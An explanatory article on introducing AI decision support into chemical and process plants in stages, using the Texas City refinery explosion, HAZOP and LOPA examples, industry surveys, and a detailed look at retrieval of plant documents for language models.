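# Introducing AI decision support in chemical and process plants, stage by stage

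## How hazardous plants keep risks under control

Chemical plants, oil refineries, fuel terminals and similar sites hold large amounts of material that can burn, explode or poison people. The companies that run them control those risks with hazard studies, alarms, automatic shutdowns and formal reviews of changes. Researchers and some of these companies are now trying out AI in parts of this work, from searching a plant's documents to adjusting its controls. The review *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) found that most such systems are still concepts, prototypes or limited pilots. Whether an AI tool makes a plant safer depends a good deal on what the existing safeguards do and where they tend to fail.

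A major accident is a large fire, explosion or toxic release that can kill many people at once. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the online text of the main US workplace rule for such plants, uses the term "catastrophic release" for a major uncontrolled emission, fire or explosion that seriously endangers employees. Process safety management is the organised work of preventing these events, while the more familiar kind of workplace safety deals with slips, trips and falls. Major accidents are so rare that a site can go years without one while its alarms and valves decay. Minor injuries happen often enough for a site to count them every month, but that count doesn't measure the condition of this equipment.

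The standard example is BP's refinery at Texas City, in the United States, where explosions on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, found in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that the refinery had a very low personal injury rate and that BP's managers had taken this as a measure of overall safety. In January 2005, consultants had reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" among the staff. Six days before the explosions, the head of the site sent supervisors a summary describing the year's safety performance so far as possibly the best ever.

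### A tower that can overfill

Suppose a plant has a distillation tower, a tall steel column that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. A pump feeds the mixture into the side. Heat turns the lighter part into vapour, which leaves through a pipe at the top, while the heavier part collects at the bottom and drains through a valve. If the pump keeps running while the drain valve is shut, the liquid rises, and after a few hours it reaches the top and spills into the vapour pipe.

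Normal control usually prevents this. A level transmitter measures the depth of the pool, and a controller opens the drain valve further as the level rises. If that loop fails, a high-level alarm sounds in the control room. An operator then has to notice the alarm, work out that the tower is filling, and cut the feed in time.

Should the operator miss it, the tower also has a safety instrumented system: separate sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state automatically when the process crosses a limit. Here that means a second level sensor, with its own logic unit, which closes a valve on the feed line. Finally there is a relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high for the equipment. It works mechanically and needs no decision from anyone. What it lets out has to go somewhere, though, and the designers of this tower sized the drum and flare behind the relief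 valve for vapour. (A flare is a stack that burns off waste gas.)

Engineers call a safeguard a protection layer if it can stop an accident sequence independently of the cause and of the other safeguards. The automatic shutdown and the operator's response to the alarm can both qualify, but normal control cannot, because its failure starts the sequence. The relief valve is a doubtful case. It may keep the tower from bursting, but if the tower is full of liquid, the liquid escapes through the valve.

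Something very close to this happened at Texas City. According to CSB, a crew restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for over three hours while none flowed out. The level transmitter showed the level falling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to use. The tower had no automatic shutdown on high level. Three relief valves opened for six minutes and sent liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overfilled, and liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

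The investigators' report ranks safeguards by reliability. Passive measures, such as keeping less hazardous material on site, rank highest because little in them can fail. Active equipment, such as emergency shutdown systems, comes next. Written procedures rank lowest because they depend on people making correct decisions while busy, stressed or tired. The Texas City operators were probably tired, having worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

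### One row of a HAZOP

Plants usually find such sequences in advance with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides the plant into sections, called nodes, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to the flow, pressure, temperature and level in each. For every deviation that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. Miller and Lakhani (2025), in *PHAs*, trace the method to 1963, when three people at the British company ICI met regularly for several months to go through the design of a phenol plant. PHA stands for process hazard analysis, the general name for this kind of study, and HAZOP is one of several accepted methods. The US rule requires a team with expertise in engineering and operations. At least one member must have experience with the particular process, and one must know the study method.

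For the tower, the row for "more level" might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Distillation tower, bottom section |
| Deviation | More level |
| Cause | Level control fails and the drain valve stays shut while the feed pump runs |
| Consequence | Liquid fills the tower and enters the vapour pipe. The relief valve opens, liquid overfills the relief drum and escapes from the flare stack. Vapour cloud, possible explosion, several deaths |
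| Safeguards | High-level alarm with operator response; automatic feed shutdown; relief valve |
| Action | Process engineer to confirm that the shutdown's level sensor shares no parts with the control loop, and to calculate how much liquid the relief drum can hold |

Many teams stop describing a consequence too early. Miller and Lakhani, who work for a risk consultancy, put this first in a list of ten common omissions. A team might record "potential overpressurization" without saying what the pressure would do. A vessel at 1.3 times its maximum allowable pressure may bulge and survive, but at 3.5 times it will almost certainly fail catastrophically. Miller and Lakhani also recommend a separate entry for the place where each relief valve discharges. That advice matters a lot for the tower, because a team that wrote "high pressure; relief valve protects the vessel" and moved on would have stopped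 at the point where the Texas City release began.

### Putting numbers on the layers

A HAZOP team mostly judges risk in words. When a scenario is severe or hard to judge, an analyst can follow up with a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies how often the cause occurs by the chance that each protection layer fails when needed.

Take some illustrative numbers for the tower. Level control fails in the dangerous direction 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, which is also the typical figure for a control loop in teaching slides from Purdue University. The operator fails to respond in time on 1 occasion in 10. The automatic shutdown fails on 1 occasion in 100. Then:

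0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

That is one overfill accident in 10,000 years. The calculation doesn't count the relief valve as protection, because the accident is liquid escaping through it. The company then compares the result with the risk it has decided to tolerate. If its limit for an accident with several deaths is 0.00001 a year, the tower's risk is ten times too high, and it needs another layer of protection or a more reliable shutdown. Without an automatic shutdown, the calculation gives 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century.

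The multiplication holds only if the layers fail independently. The chance that two safeguards both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *given that the first already has*. LOPA uses the second safeguard's ordinary failure rate for that second term, which is fine as long as the first failure doesn't make the second more likely.

Suppose instead that the alarm takes its reading from the same transmitter as the control loop, and that a stuck transmitter causes half of all control failures. In that half the alarm never sounds and the operator has nothing to respond to, so this layer fails every time:

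0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) × 0.01 = 0.00055 per year

The true frequency is more than five times the calculated one. If the shutdown also reads that transmitter, half of the control failures lead directly to the accident, and the accident frequency rises to about 0.05 a year, or once in twenty years. The risk would be 500 times higher, although the P&ID would show the same number of safeguards.

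The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) puts independence first in its list of what a protection layer needs. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of the originators of layer of protection analysis (LOPA), Bridges and Dowell, explains what this means in practice. An analyst may count a shift crew as a protection layer only once in a scenario, even if different crew members would respond. Two ordinary control loops count as two layers only if they have separate sensors, processors, input and output cards, and valves. If layers share something important, the analyst has to use a fuller method than LOPA, such as a fault tree, that can represent the shared part.

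Bridges and colleagues think people rarely break the independence rule on purpose. In their experience, a bigger problem is that analysts pick failure rates from a list and nobody checks that the plant's own equipment achieves them. Several companies found, for example, that a relief valve itself would fail to work between 0.1% and 2% of the time. They also found that between 1% and 4% of the time, someone had disabled the relief valve by leaving an isolation valve next to it closed, even where the isolation valve was tagged to stay open. The committee behind the industry's guidebook therefore told sites with such isolation valves to assume a 10% failure rate until they could prove a lower one or had installed something more reliable than a tag.

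The human layer is even less certain, because most of the companies that Bridges and colleagues deal with test their instruments but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. This is the consultants' impression from hundreds of clients, and they give no count. If they are roughly right, many sites have never checked the "1 in 10" assumed for the tower's operator.

### Drawings, records and changes

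All of these studies start from documents, the most important of which is the piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), which shows a plant's pipes, vessels, valves and instruments. A team can see from the tower's P&ID which sensor feeds which controller and whether there is an isolation valve beside the relief valve.

The P&ID is part of what is called process safety information. Under the US rule, this also includes the hazards of the chemicals, the process chemistry, the maximum amount of material on site, the design basis of the relief system, the safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow, and the consequences of exceeding those limits. The employer must compile this information before the hazard study starts.

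Errors in this material lead to errors in the plant. At Texas City, CSB investigators found that a level transmitter had been wrongly calibrated because an out-of-date data sheet gave the wrong density for the liquid. The list of safe operating limits gave no upper limit for the level in the tower, so the refinery's computer program for recording departures from operating limits could not record a high level. In over three-quarters of the tower's start-ups during the previous five years, the level had risen above the transmitter's range, and the operators had not reported it.

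Management of change is the formal review a plant must complete before altering equipment, procedures or software. It is meant to keep the documents consistent with the plant. The US rule requires the employer to consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must then inform and train the people affected before start-up, and update the process safety information. Replacing a part with another that meets the same specification is exempt. On the tower, a new transmitter of the same type and range would need no review, but moving the alarm point would, as would switching to a lighter feed, because the existing transmitter might give wrong readings with it.

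CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, points out that the rule does not require a review of budget cuts, staff reductions or reorganisations, all of which had weakened process safety at Texas City. CSB had asked for an amendment after the accident and still classed the regulator's response as unacceptable. As of August 2026, the rule still covered only changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities.

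A team must also revisit the hazard study at least every five years to check that it matches how the plant now runs. In between, equipment ages, feedstocks change and operators find workarounds, and the study will not reflect these changes unless a change review identified them.

### Where the time goes, and what the studies miss

A HAZOP takes experienced engineers and operators away from their other work, often for weeks. Miller and Lakhani advise postponing a session rather than holding it without the right people, and planning the schedule so that a postponement does not break a legal deadline. Most of their remedies for weak studies require more writing: fuller consequences, incident numbers, and the reference number of every change since the last study. LOPA adds more work. Its originators expected analysts to use it on perhaps 1 to 5% of the scenarios a study found, but Bridges and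 colleagues report that some clients insist on it for every one. They consider this wasteful, and also harmful when it happens during the HAZOP meeting, because it interrupts the search for new scenarios.

Someone then has to carry out the actions that hazard studies recommend. A 2001 audit at Texas City found 9% of the site's hazard-study recommendations still open, some dating from 1993. Later audits found that the training coordinator for the unit that exploded spent only about 5% of his time on training. He spent the rest on work that included filling in for absent supervisors, supporting maintenance projects and working through HAZOP actions. The control room was also short-staffed. The site had added a third unit to one control-room operator's job, and on the day of the accident nobody assigned the second operator that a staffing assessment had recommended for start-ups.

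A HAZOP can still miss an important scenario. Teams carried out HAZOPs on the Texas City unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003, and none identified that overfilling the tower could send liquid out through the relief system. The 1998 team did not consider a February 1994 incident in which operators overfilled another tower in the same unit and vapour poured from the same stack.

Such gaps arise partly because teams drop scenarios that would take two independent failures at once, a habit practitioners call "double jeopardy". Miller and Lakhani object that catastrophic accidents usually involve several failures within the same period. The Texas City sequence required a closed valve, a false level reading and a silent alarm, and a team applying double jeopardy would have dropped it early. The failures may also be less independent than they look, because poor maintenance can disable a transmitter and an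 alarm in the same year. Miller and Lakhani add that teams neglect human error and discuss past incidents without writing them down. Their list comes from practice and gives no frequencies, so it is only a guide to the kinds of omission.

The method itself also has weaknesses. A published critique of HAZOP, summarised by the process-safety firm Primatech, found that the guide words have limits, that teams get little guidance on how to identify causes, and that the method works poorly for combined or repeated deviations and for hazards from chemical reactions.

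### Two families of AI

Language models are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and draft documents. Many can also read images, possibly including drawings. They suit the paperwork of process safety. An engineer might ask one for the design basis of the tower's relief valve or for possible causes of "more level", and researchers have tested them on drafting whole HAZOPs. Developers often add retrieval-augmented generation, which finds passages in a document store and gives them to the model to answer from. A language model's typical fault is hallucination, a fluent but unsupported statement, such as an alarm setting that appears in no plant document.

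The other family consists of models trained on a plant's sensor records of level, flow, temperature and pressure. Some do anomaly detection, which finds data that depart from a learned or calculated pattern of normal operation. Others issue predictive alerts, which warn earlier than the ordinary alarm that a limit or failure is likely to be reached. On the tower, such a model could compare the flow in with the flow out and flag that a falling level reading is inconsistent with them. The control-room display at Texas City did not make that mismatch clear. Ziani, Hassall and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence in process safety and risk management*, warn that these models depend on the quality of their data, that people find their results hard to interpret, and that chemical plants lack large historical datasets to train them on. The models can also drift, growing less accurate as the plant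 changes. If a model and the control loop read the same transmitter, a stuck transmitter can mislead both, as with the shared alarm in the LOPA example.

Users of either family are prone to automation bias, which means they tend to accept a machine's output, or miss what it leaves out, instead of checking independently. An engineer might approve a drafted HAZOP row that omits the relief drum, or an operator might assume the tower is not filling because there is no alert.

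## What separates one stage of AI use from the next

The harm an unchecked AI answer can do depends on where the answer is used. If an engineer approves a poor HAZOP row, colleagues have weeks to notice, but an operator who trusts a screen showing no warnings may have only minutes to notice a problem. It therefore helps to divide the uses of AI in a plant into stages, each defined by what the output may influence and who checks it first. The five stages below run from looking up information to moving valves. The times are approximate, and plants and suppliers often divide the stages differently.

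| Stage | Input | Output | Who acts on it | Time to check | Worst plausible effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Document retrieval | A question and the plant's document store | A passage or summary, with its source | Engineer, technician or operator | Minutes to days | Someone works from a wrong or outdated value |
| 2. Hazard-study drafting | P&IDs, process safety information, earlier studies | Draft causes, consequences and safeguards | HAZOP team | Days to weeks | The team misses a scenario, and the plant runs for years without a safeguard it needs |
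| 3. Detection of abnormal conditions | Live and past sensor readings | A flag that the plant has left its normal pattern | Operator or engineer | Minutes to hours | A real fault gets no flag, or gets lost among false ones |
| 4. Predictive alerts | Live readings and a model of how a condition develops | A warning that a limit or failure is likely | Operator or maintenance planner | Minutes for a process limit, weeks for a worn machine | An operator takes the wrong action, or waits for an alert that never comes |
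| 5. Recommended or limited control changes | Live readings, operating limits and a goal such as saving energy | A new controller setting or valve position | Operator who approves it, or the control system directly | Minutes, or none if the change is automatic | The plant moves towards a dangerous limit faster than people can respond, and only the automatic shutdown is left |

### Why the stages come in this order

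The order of the stages reflects four variables. The simplest is how much time people have to check the AI's output. A HAZOP team can spend half an hour on one drafted row and return to it the next day, while an operator who reads that the tower will be full in twenty minutes has to decide within a few minutes. But time only helps people who have something independent to check against. The crew at Texas City had hours, but no reliable way to see the liquid level in the tower.

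The next difference between stages is how reversible errors are. An engineer can delete a wrong summary, and an operator can return a controller to its old setting, but nobody can recover a vapour cloud once it has escaped from a tower. Most AI errors can be reversed until a particular moment, such as when a technician enters the wrong number or the liquid reaches the vapour pipe. That moment tends to come sooner in the later stages.

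An AI use is closer to the physical plant when fewer human decisions lie between the AI's output and a valve. An automatic control change reaches the valve with no human decision, while a retrieved passage usually goes through several. An engineer reads it and writes a procedure, a supervisor approves the procedure, and an operator follows it.

The remaining variable, whether the AI affects a protection layer, doesn't follow the order of the table. A HAZOP study influences which protection layers the tower gets, and five years may pass before another team looks at it, so an AI that drafts rows for the study can affect protection without operating any valve. A control change that saves a little steam, by contrast, might go ahead without a human check and at worst spoil an hour's product, provided an independent shutdown still protects the tower.

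### What automation ladders measure

Automation suppliers, consultants and plant operators have published their own sets of levels, several of which borrow from those for self-driving cars. *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, written by Wiese for the supplier ABB, applies the car industry's levels to plants. *The Autonomous Industrial Plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same comparison and discusses how feasible full autonomy is in the process industry.

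Control Global's *Industrial autonomy* gives a typical scale. Operators lead at levels 0 to 2 with help from the system, the system leads at levels 3 and 4 with help from people, and level 5 needs no human intervention. Yokogawa's *Symbiotic autonomy in the process industry* describes level 5 as a "highly idealised state", even though Yokogawa sells automation. ABB's *Autonomous systems* is more hopeful, describing it as feasible that some industrial uses will reach level 4 or 5 before cars do, partly because plants are fenced off and well controlled.

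The research firm ARC published a similar ladder in 2020, with levels 1 and 2 for automation and levels 3 to 5 for autonomy. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, notes that ARC describes the levels only in general terms and doesn't explain how to implement them. The three work for companies that run plants (Cargill, Nobian and Shell). Their paper presents a maturity model from two associations of automation users, WIB and NAMUR.

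Craig, in *Bots and Brains*, a set of slides from a process-safety consultancy, has four levels with a plant example for each:

- **Level 1:** an operator adjusts everything by hand.
- **Level 2:** a refinery system issues predictive maintenance alerts, and the operator decides what to do.
- **Level 3:** the system runs a distillation column, adjusting the heating and flows by itself, while an operator supervises and steps in when prompted.
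- **Level 4:** a whole production line for a chemical such as ammonia runs itself, and people intervene only in emergencies, failures or unforeseen situations.

These ladders all measure how much of the operating work people have handed over. That is useful for planning a control room, but it leaves out much of what matters for accidents. Looking up a document or drafting a hazard study barely counts on them, because neither operates the plant. Handing work over also isn't dangerous in itself. The tower's automatic shutdown acts without anyone's approval, yet in the LOPA calculation it fails a tenth as often as the operator. It does one simple thing that technicians can test, and it shares no parts with the level control.

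A single level for a whole plant can also mislead. According to Wiese, operators run a plant at level 0 during start-up, so the same tower might be at level 3 for months of steady running and drop to level 0 on the day a crew restarts it. The Texas City explosions happened during a restart, when a "level 3" rating based on steady running would not have applied.

### What the AI does to the protection layers

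Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, start from the safeguards instead. They work on safety technology at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, and their term for a safeguard is a barrier. A technical barrier element is a piece of engineering, such as a shutdown valve. An operational one is a safety-critical task that people perform, such as responding to an alarm. They distinguish three roles for AI:

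- AI can be a technical barrier element itself, for example by shutting down equipment.
- AI can influence how well the technical barriers work, for example by monitoring their condition.
- AI can influence how well operators perform safety-critical tasks, for example by diagnosing the plant's condition while alarms flood the control room.

The tower's LOPA result of 0.0001 accidents a year assumes that the operator fails on 1 occasion in 10. If an AI alert reduces that to 1 in 20, the accident frequency halves to 0.00005 a year. If operators instead come to rely on the alert and stop watching the level themselves, so that they fail on 1 occasion in 5, the frequency doubles to 0.0002. The same software could produce either result, and testing the software alone would not show which.

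Suppose an AI system monitors the shutdown valve, and the company starts testing the valve every two years instead of every year because the system has flagged no fault. A valve that sticks between tests stays stuck, on average, for half the interval. If the AI can't detect that kind of sticking, the shutdown's chance of failure roughly doubles, and so does the accident frequency. Yet the AI would rank near the bottom of an automation ladder, because it hasn't sent a signal to any valve.

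An AI system that closed the feed valve itself would have to meet the standard for a technical barrier. Ringstad and colleagues write that such barriers should be as independent as practicable of failures elsewhere. They also note that some AI systems go on learning and can get worse as well as better, whereas conventional shutdown software keeps the performance it had when the company qualified it. They therefore want qualification to cover the AI system's whole life.

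Ringstad and colleagues are also sceptical of proposals that treat a human overseer as the ultimate barrier, because these assume that a person can watch the system and step in. I find this the most useful part of the paper, because "a person checks it" is the answer most companies give at every stage. The three roles do not cover retrieval or hazard-study drafting very well, because those uses mostly affect which barriers a plant has and what people know about them. Ringstad and colleagues say the approach could be extended to design, competence and risk management, and that practical tools for applying it still need work.

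### A lookup that reaches the plant

The order of the stages fails most clearly with a trip setting, the value at which an automatic shutdown acts. A technician recalibrating the tower's shutdown sensor might ask a retrieval tool for the setting. The approved value is 75% of the sensor's range, but the document store also holds an old data sheet that gives 95%, from when the tower processed a heavier liquid. If the tool returns 95% and the technician enters it, the shutdown will never act, because with today's lighter liquid the reading levels off at about 85%, however full the tower gets.

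The technician believes this is the approved value, so nobody starts a management-of-change review. The control loop works as usual, and nothing happens that day. But the tower has lost a protection layer, which raises the accident frequency from 0.0001 to 0.01 a year, the same as if the company had never installed the shutdown. The error could last until a thorough test or a real overfill. The out-of-date data sheet at Texas City caused a similar fault without any AI.

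The stage depends on how a tool is used rather than on its technology. The same retrieval tool is low-risk when an engineer uses it to read up on a tower's history, and high-risk when a technician uses it to find a number to enter on a calibration screen. A plant could keep the tool for both uses, but the second needs the same checks as a control change. The technician opens the current, approved document, and a second person compares the number with it before anyone enters it.

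*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) is about giving language models, which many people know as tools for searching and writing, a limited supervisory role when a chemical process behaves abnormally. AI agents are even harder to place in one stage because they carry out tasks of several steps. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, describes agents that link reports, inspections and change requests to find patterns. Such an agent retrieves documents and detects problems in one run, so it makes sense to classify each of its outputs by what people do with it.

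### What one stage supplies to the next

To use document retrieval, a plant has to remove superseded data sheets, mark the current P&ID revisions and find missing documents. A language model needs the same cleaned-up documents to draft a HAZOP. The finished study lists the deviations that matter, the instruments that would reveal them and the safeguards that share a sensor, so the people building a detection model can see where a false reading would do the most damage.

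The detection stage supplies tested data and a record of false flags. Predictive alerts add forecasts, which will be unreliable if the transmitters they depend on are unreliable. After some months of alerts, staff also have a record of how often the predictions came true and what operators did about them. Before the AI recommends control changes, the plant needs that record and operators who have seen the system fail and can run the plant without it.

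In practice, the data are often not ready. Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council's *The Safety Shift* (2026) reports a survey of 1,053 US safety leaders, conducted in February and March 2026. Only 11% called their organisation's safety processes fully digital, and 30% had digital permits to work, the forms that authorise hazardous maintenance jobs. If a permit exists only on paper, a detection model can't distinguish a failed pump from one that a maintenance crew has deliberately isolated.

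A plant can skip some of these stages. The first two work on documents and the other three on sensor readings, and the two tracks are only loosely connected. A refinery with a good hazard study and years of reliable sensor records could begin with detection and never use a language model. It could also go from detection to recommended control changes without issuing predictive alerts. *Autonomy is a journey, not a switch*, an article in the trade magazine Smart Industry, argues that autonomy emerges first in optimisation and process control, at the far end of the table. The stages are ranked by how much checking each use needs, which is not necessarily the order in which plants have adopted them.

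Skipping detection and going straight to control changes is much harder to justify. A system that adjusts the tower's drain valve has to recognise a stuck level transmitter, or it will respond to a false reading as if it were correct. Drafting hazard studies from uncleaned documents is a poor idea for a similar reason. Whichever stage a plant starts with, Shah advises beginning with a clearly defined task, an accountable owner and a limited pilot, and treating the introduction of AI as a change that needs its own hazard assessment.

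### How far industry has got

*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the most detailed picture. It collected 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors. Of these, 150 came from an anonymous online survey between August and November 2024, and HSE staff added others they knew of. The largest specific use was generating health and safety documents, at 25.1%, and chemicals was one of the sectors with a significant share of it. Some respondents were using generative AI to help with HAZOPs.

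Control of plant or equipment made up 21.0%, but this category includes driverless vehicles, robots and drones as well as some process control. The sectors most strongly represented in it were construction, logistics and manufacturing. In one process control example from the collection, AI models set fill-level limits as the plant runs and monitor for overpressure. On a tower like the one above, such a model would be changing a limit that people rely on to prevent an overfill.

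Chambers and colleagues acknowledge their survey's weaknesses. Respondents volunteered, largely through LinkedIn, and described their own systems, so the shares don't represent British industry. A third of the uses (82) fitted none of the main categories. Depending on the category, 6% to 11% of answers about the type of technology were "don't know". One company reported that GPT-4 wrote its safety documents with over 90% accuracy. It didn't use the tool for high-risk operations, but the only method of assurance it gave was review by managers.

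The best available figures on AI in process safety come from Sphera, which sells safety software and consulting. Sphera (2025) surveyed 300 senior process safety professionals in six countries and found that 42% were using AI or planning to. Its *Process Safety Report Insights 2025* (2025) puts the share already using AI to improve their process safety programmes at 24%, and lists data quality (46%), privacy (45%) and skills (35%) as the most common barriers. All respondents came from organisations with a turnover above $500 million, and about a third worked outside asset-intensive sectors such as chemicals, mining and oil. Sphera also found more AI use among companies with outside providers (52%) than among those that manage safety in-house (29%). I wouldn't read much into that difference, because Sphera is such a provider and larger budgets could explain both the use of outside providers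 and the use of AI.

In November 2026, the trade press article *AI in Workplace Safety Moves Beyond Experimentation* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reported much higher figures: 20% of US respondents had integrated AI extensively into their safety programmes, 62% made moderate or limited use of it, and 16% were exploring or piloting it. The respondents were the 1,053 people surveyed for *The Safety Shift*, so their answers date from February and March. Wolters Kluwer, one of the survey's two sponsors, sells safety software under the name Enablon. The survey covers environment, health and safety in general, from training records to data sheets. Wolters Kluwer's *Evaluating AI adoption for EHS across US industries* (2026) places energy and chemicals, and oil and gas, among the leading industries, but a chemical company can count as a leader without using AI in its process operations.

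Other surveys give a wide spread:

| Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 professionals at a Wolters Kluwer conference in Paris | Published November 2025 | 41% just beginning to explore AI, 3% scaling it across several processes |
| Safety professionals surveyed by Astutis, a British training provider | 2026 | 1 in 10 actively use AI |
| Nearly 1,000 professionals surveyed by the American Society of Safety Professionals | July–August 2026 | 86% in organisations that are exploring, piloting or scaling AI |

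The first row comes from Wolters Kluwer (2025), the second from FMJ's *Safety professionals warn of AI over-reliance risk as adoption accelerates*, and the third from Naidu (2026), in *ASSP Survey Finds AI Adoption Growing in Workplace Safety*. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions. Astutis asked people about their own use, while ASSP asked about their organisations and counted those still exploring what AI could do. In the ASSP survey, 59% of respondents cited the lack of a clear owner, champion or organisational priority for AI as a barrier.

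None of these surveys separates the five stages, so they don't show how many plants let AI recommend or make control changes. *Artificial intelligence in process safety* (Selvam, Raja and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect slow progress in the stages that use plant data: incident records are sparse and biased, and algorithms are hard to validate under real plant conditions.

In *The Safety Shift*, 44% of respondents said they planned to rely partly on automation or AI to replace retiring safety staff. This worries me more than the adoption rates, because every stage in the table depends on an experienced person who can tell when the output is wrong, and those people are retiring.

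## Finding and summarising plant documents

Language models usually answer questions about a plant's own documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds passages and the model relies on them and cites them in its answer. The model has usually never seen these documents in training, so a wrong or missing passage tends to produce a wrong answer.

Suppose a technician asks about the example tower: "What is the high-level trip setting and who may bypass it?" Bypassing a trip means temporarily disabling the automatic shutdown, for instance while testing its sensor. The answer is in two documents. The trip schedule, a table of all the automatic shutdowns on the unit, lists the tower's shutdown sensor, LT-202, with a trip at 75% of its range. The site's bypass procedure lets the shift manager authorise a bypass for up to 12 hours, provided an operator watches the level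 another way throughout. A longer bypass needs a management-of-change review.

### Turning files into passages

The software starts by extracting text from each file. This is easy for a PDF exported from design software, which already contains the characters. In a scan, the software has to recognise each character from its shape and can misread a smudged "75" as "15". Poorly extracted text also makes search less accurate. Xu (2026), in *Index Light, Reason Deep*, found that adding page text to the search index improved retrieval by 21 percentage points for bridge drawings exported from design software, but worsened it by 41 points for a scanned steel catalogue. For poor scans, Xu therefore indexes only titles, section headings and drawing numbers.

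Sometimes plant documents don't need to be scanned because design software can export the same information as a table. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that GE Vernova, a maker of power-plant equipment, has installed at two gas power plants to trace which conditions can trigger a shutdown. Engineers normally exchange this control logic as a PDF, which ran to 6,979 pages for one turbine controller. The team first had an image-reading model extract the logic from the pages. Only 51% of the connections it reported were real, and it copied 36% of the logic equations exactly. Some of its errors dropped a "not", which reverses a condition. The controls engineers then pointed out that the design software could export the same logic as a table, which loaded in under ten seconds.

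The tower may have a similar source, because its shutdown logic unit holds the trip setting in a configuration file. The shutdown will act on the setting in that file, so if it differs from the one the company approved in the trip schedule, someone needs to find out why.

Next, the software splits the text into passages, often by cutting it every few hundred characters. This works badly for tables. In the trip schedule, the column headings "High alarm" and "Trip" are at the top of the page, and the row for LT-202 is much further down. If a cut falls between them, the model receives "LT-202, 65, 75" with nothing to show which number is the trip.

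Taiwo and Yusoff (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents*, compared four ways of splitting 60 documents at Nigeria LNG, a gas company. They asked 60 questions, and people graded the retrieved passages. A question scored 1 if the first result was relevant, ½ if the first relevant result came second, ⅓ if it came third, and so on. Splitting at the document's own headings gave the best average, 0.64, against 0.58 for splitting at a fixed length. But it did worse on a measure that also counts how many of the relevant passages are in the top five (0.15 against 0.18). The technician's question needs passages from two documents, so the lower score on the second measure could matter as much as the higher score on the first.

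### Drawings

All four of Taiwo and Yusoff's methods scored between 0.05 and 0.11 on piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs). A text search can find the label "LT-202" on a drawing, but it doesn't capture the lines that show what the sensor is connected to.

Models that read images do better, though not well enough to rely on for decisions about a trip. *Enginuity* (2026) tested leading models on diagrams from US military service manuals. The models located 61% to 87% of the components, but scored only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 on questions that required reasoning about a diagram.

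A more promising route is to store the drawing as data, with a record for every pump, valve and sensor and for every connection between them. Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026), in *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*, found that models answered 18% more accurately from such records than from images of the same P&IDs, and their best set-up reached 91% accuracy. But most industrial P&IDs are still PDFs or paper, and a plant that converts them with image-reading software risks the errors that Fu and Gabriel encountered. Until the plant has checked the conversion, a tool that finds the right sheet for an engineer to read is safer.

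### Searching by meaning and by tag number

To search by meaning, software turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the question and returns the passages with the closest lists. This finds a procedure titled "Override authorisation" even though the technician wrote "bypass". It is poor at telling LT-202 from LT-220, because the passages around the two tags may be almost identical. Keyword search matches the exact tag and gives rare words more weight, but it would miss the override procedure when the technician searched for "bypass".

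Engineering libraries are full of near-identical pages, which keyword search can tell apart better than search by meaning. Xu's bridge project had over 500 drawings, many of the same type but for different bridges. Keyword search on titles and drawing numbers put the right page in the first three results for 68.0% of 1,323 questions, against 30.7% for search by meaning. Most systems now combine the two methods. Adding keyword search helps less in more ordinary collections. *PILLAR* (2026) cites a test by the AI company Anthropic in which it reduced retrieval failures from 3.7% to 2.9%.

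Exact matching does not help when two things have the same name. In one controller at GE Vernova's power plants, the block name "RUNG_1" occurs in more than 150 places. If a user asks about it, the assistant lists the candidates for the user to choose from. A plant tool needs to do the same, because a site with several towers has several high-level trips, and the technician may not have typed a tag.

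### The superseded data sheet

After the search, many systems use a second model to read each candidate passage alongside the question and re-rank the list. This removes some irrelevant passages but does little about superseded ones. For example, the tower's old data sheet, which gives the 95% trip used when the liquid was heavier, is just as relevant to the question as the current schedule.

Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, measured how much old versions of documents reduce the accuracy of answers. They asked 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents. Ordinary retrieval led to correct answers for 34% to 58% of the questions, depending on the language model, while a system that kept track of versions reached 84% to 94%. On UK laws with successive amendments, the ranges were 21% to 26% and 68% to 75%. Data sheets are a different kind of document but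 present the same difficulty, since two versions may differ by a single number.

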